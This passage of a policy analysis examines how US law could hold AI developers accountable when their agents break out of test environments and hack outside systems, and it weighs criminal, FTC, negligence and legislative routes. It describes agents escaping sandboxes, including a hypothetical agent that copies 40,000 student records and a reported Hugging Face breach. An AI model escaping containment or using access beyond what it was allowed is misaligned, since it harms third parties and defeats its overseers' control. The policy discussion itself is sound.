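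Neil Chilson traced the break-ins to choices made by the people who set up and ran the tests. He argued that the law can require them to make those choices "with reasonable care" and hold them responsible when they don't. His main tool would be Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If regulators find that current law gives developers "too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms", he would consider a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks. His position is therefore closer to the Democrats' than his slogan, "put our existing laws to work", suggests. Representative Maxwell Frost also holds developers responsible for securing their own systems.

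Morgan Plummer doubts that the industry will regulate itself. Besides incident reports, he asked Congress to make developers test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. He also wants independent evaluators to have enough access to check that safeguards work and to track the pace of development inside the companies. Major developers accepted independent evaluations in safety commitments they made with President Trump. These commitments are nonbinding, as White notes, so a company could back out when an evaluation became inconvenient.

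Chilson and Plummer therefore disagree more about when the government should step in than about who is responsible. Chilson relies mainly on penalties after a developer has been careless, while Plummer wants someone to check before anything goes wrong.

Republicans who did not speak at the hearing are less united than those who did. In the October letter, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also asked for federal safety standards and for tests of whether a model can escape its test environment, according to Johnson. Josh Hawley of Missouri has suggested making developers criminally liable when their agents hack someone.

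### Why the hacking law may not apply

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent by asking it to find a file on a practice network, but an engineer has left an internet connection open. The agent reaches the internet, finds a working password there, and logs in to the systems of a small company that keeps records for school districts. It copies 40,000 student records while looking for anything that might help with its task. The developer doesn't notice until the next morning.

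Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that prosecutors would have an easy case if an employee had carried out the Hugging Face breach. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach would produce something like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

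Replacing the employee with an AI agent changes the legal answer, though. When an employee intends a crime, courts can often attribute that intent to the employer. Criminal law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person with intentions of its own, so prosecutors have to show that a human had the intent.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and take information from it. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. In the example, the engineer knew only that a test was running. The act also punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look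 to the current statute for a charge in such cases.

In an early case under the act, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. The program spread far more aggressively than he had planned and disabled thousands of machines. The court upheld the conviction because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. By contrast, the developer in the example did not mean to get into the record company's computers at all.

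Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that developers can no longer use this defense. The first company whose agent broke out could say it had not known this was possible, but after several incidents, no developer can. But a developer can know about a risk without intending the harm, just as a delivery company knows that one of its drivers will eventually hit somebody but does not intend the crash. Going ahead despite a known risk is usually recklessness or negligence, and the act requires more than either for the break-in itself.

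Kajunju's argument would be much stronger if an engineer saw the agent inside the record company's system at 2 p.m. and left it running until 6 p.m. to see what it would do. But making liability depend on knowledge gives developers a reason not to watch their agents closely, because those that do are more likely to acquire guilty knowledge. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but not ordinary inattention.

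Hawley's amendment would close the gap directly. Bailey is unsure that changing the act would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could instead make it a crime to recklessly run any software that breaks into other people's computers. That would cover a developer that ignored three earlier breakouts, which seems right. It might also deter careful companies from running the tests that reveal what a model can do, so Congress would have to define recklessness narrowly.

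None of this helps ordinary criminals. Someone who sends an AI agent to break into a hospital intends the break-in, so the act covers it as fully as any other hack. Burlison is right about those cases, where the hard part is catching the attacker.

### What the FTC and civil courts could do

The developer in the example could still face legal consequences without having committed a crime.

| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Likely result |
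|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, criminal charge | Justice Department | Someone meant the agent to get in without permission | No charge |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, civil suit | The record company | The same violation, usually with at least $5,000 in losses | The suit fails |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | Possibly an order to fix its testing |
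| Negligence | The record company, perhaps families | The developer owed them care, was careless, and caused harm the law compensates | Uncertain |

Deception would be the simpler claim for the FTC. If the developer had told the public that it ran its tests in sealed environments, the open connection would make that statement false. To prove unfairness, the agency would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits did not outweigh. Students could hardly have avoided the injury here. The FTC has long used Section 5 against companies with poor data security, and a federal appeals court upheld that use in 2015. But most of those companies had failed to protect information they held themselves, whereas this developer endangered information held by an unrelated organization.

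The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It first obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. The order must be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security program without explaining what that required. An order to "contain your agents" could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would need to know what good containment requires. Technical standards of the kind Plummer's side favors would help the FTC define it.

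Negligence law fits the facts better because it does not require anyone to have intended the break-in. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is also more persuasive under negligence law, because a second breakout is foreseeable after the first, and a company that leaves a connection open anyway looks careless. The main obstacle is that many states restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The record company may have spent a great deal on investigators and lawyers and still find that a court won't make the developer pay. It could not get around this by using the hacking law, because Congress barred suits under that law for negligent software design.

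Both routes also depend on knowing who was responsible. The record company sees only a login from an unfamiliar address, so if the developer keeps quiet, the company has nobody to sue and the FTC may never open a case. As things stand, the developer would usually have no duty to report such a break-in under CIRCIA or the state AI laws. This gap is one answer to Burlison's question about where existing law is inadequate. It should matter to Chilson as much as to Plummer, because penalties for carelessness do little if nobody learns of the careless act.

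### The case for checking first

Lawsuits and FTC orders come after the damage. That may be tolerable when an agent copies records, because the developer can compensate the people affected. But if an agent shuts down a hospital's systems and a patient dies, compensation can't undo the death. The case for checking agents in advance is strongest for harms this severe.

Checking AI developers is also more practical than checking most industries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one frontier developer's proposed framework, counts roughly five frontier labs. A small team of inspectors could visit all of them, but could not visit every organization that CIRCIA covers.

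The commentary leaves open who should do the inspections but notes that with so few companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Plummer's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further. It argues that the government must do the assessments at first because a market of independent assessors does not yet exist. Approved private firms could take over later, while the government keeps the power to act. The plan depends on hiring people who can test a frontier model, but the labs want the same people and can pay them far more.

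Mandatory testing might also lead to more break-ins if Congress doesn't set rules for the test environment. Testers learn little about a model's hacking ability when it refuses to hack, so they may have to lower its safeguards. Chilson and METR say lowered safeguards contributed to this year's break-ins.

Tests therefore need to come with containment rules. These could require a developer to cut the test network off from the internet, keep a person watching, and show that the person can stop the run. According to Kelley, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants containment language along these lines in the FRONTIER Act. The rules would also need to apply before a model is released, because the Hugging Face breach happened during testing.

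Plummer also wants better protection for evaluators, and the hacking law helps explain why. It covers an outside researcher's deliberate, unauthorized probing of a developer's systems more clearly than an accidental break-in by the developer's own agent. Bailey helped develop the policies that moved the Justice Department away from prosecuting good-faith security research, but a later administration could reverse them, and they don't stop a company from suing.

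### The SAFE AI Act outline and the FRONTIER Act

Two weeks before the hearing, Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) called it sweeping and bipartisan in the headline of its release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. According to Johnson, the act would require AI companies to:

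- publish safety frameworks for their models and follow them
- disclose their practices for autonomous research and development, in which AI systems do research with little human involvement
- set up channels for working on safety and security with the government and outside researchers

Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties. Johnson's summary gives no amounts.

The outline covers part of what Plummer asked for. A channel for working with researchers could mean much less than a right of access, and the summary does not mention mandatory tests before release. Much also depends on who decides what a safety framework must contain. If each company writes its own and the law only requires the company to follow it, the company that promises least can comply most easily.

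The FRONTIER Act is further along and more detailed. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from July, describes these provisions:

- Developers publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it, covering its capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details.
- Developers report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports.
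- Large developers also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally.
- The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that hid one incident for 30 days could owe as much as $30 million.

Reporting internal risks is useful because the requirement could apply before release. But California's and New York's laws also use the phrase "critical safety incident", and their definition leaves out most break-ins like the one in the example. If Congress copies that definition, then however large the penalty, the developer would still have nothing to report.

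California already imposes some of the duties in both proposals. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* lists independent assessments and incident response plans among the things developers' frameworks must include, and companies must update the frameworks every year. The frameworks must also describe how companies protect the weights of unreleased models. This protection is mainly against theft by intruders, so a company could do it well and still leave open the connection through which its own agent gets out. For the largest developers, a federal law that repeated California's list would add national enforcement but leave this weakness in place.

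Neither proposal is likely to become law this year. The SAFE AI Act is only an outline, so a committee has no full text to amend. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so the sponsors will have to start again under Democratic chairs, who are more likely to give them a vote.

### Where Leiserson stands

Leiserson is closest to Plummer because he supports more incident reporting, although his quoted remark was only about CIRCIA. White reports no position from Leiserson on testing before release, access for evaluators, or liability for developers.

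Leiserson's record suggests some sympathy for liability. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy, which he helped carry out, called for holding software makers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions and for protecting those that follow secure practices. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that runs a dangerous test carelessly, but there is no report that he made this argument at the hearing.

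Leiserson's employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, has come closer to taking a position. In its June commentary, the institute wrote that liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It also criticized the proposed framework for stating this as a principle without turning it into a workable standard. Leiserson may not share all of the institute's view.

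Most of what he asked Congress for is compatible with both sides.

| Leiserson's request | Must Congress settle the dispute over developers first? |
|---|---|
| Carry out CIRCIA | No. It is existing law, which Burlison wants agencies to use, and it gives Democrats more reporting |
| Strengthen federal cyber institutions | No, if this means restoring CISA; yes, if it means a new office with power to test frontier models |
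| Stand in for organizations that cannot cope | No, though members would have to agree on the money |
| Rally Americans | No |
| Close further gaps in incident reporting | Only if the new duty covers AI developers |

The last request offers the best chance of a compromise. Congress could require a developer whose agent enters someone else's system without permission to tell the victim and CISA within 72 hours of finding out. This would be a new duty, so Burlison would have to accept that existing law has a gap. But it would not dictate how models are built, and it would need little updating because it would apply to any break-in, whatever software was used. The reports would provide the evidence that Chilson's approach needs, and Plummer would get one of his three mandates. Congress would still have to decide whether to adopt the other two, testing and access for evaluators.
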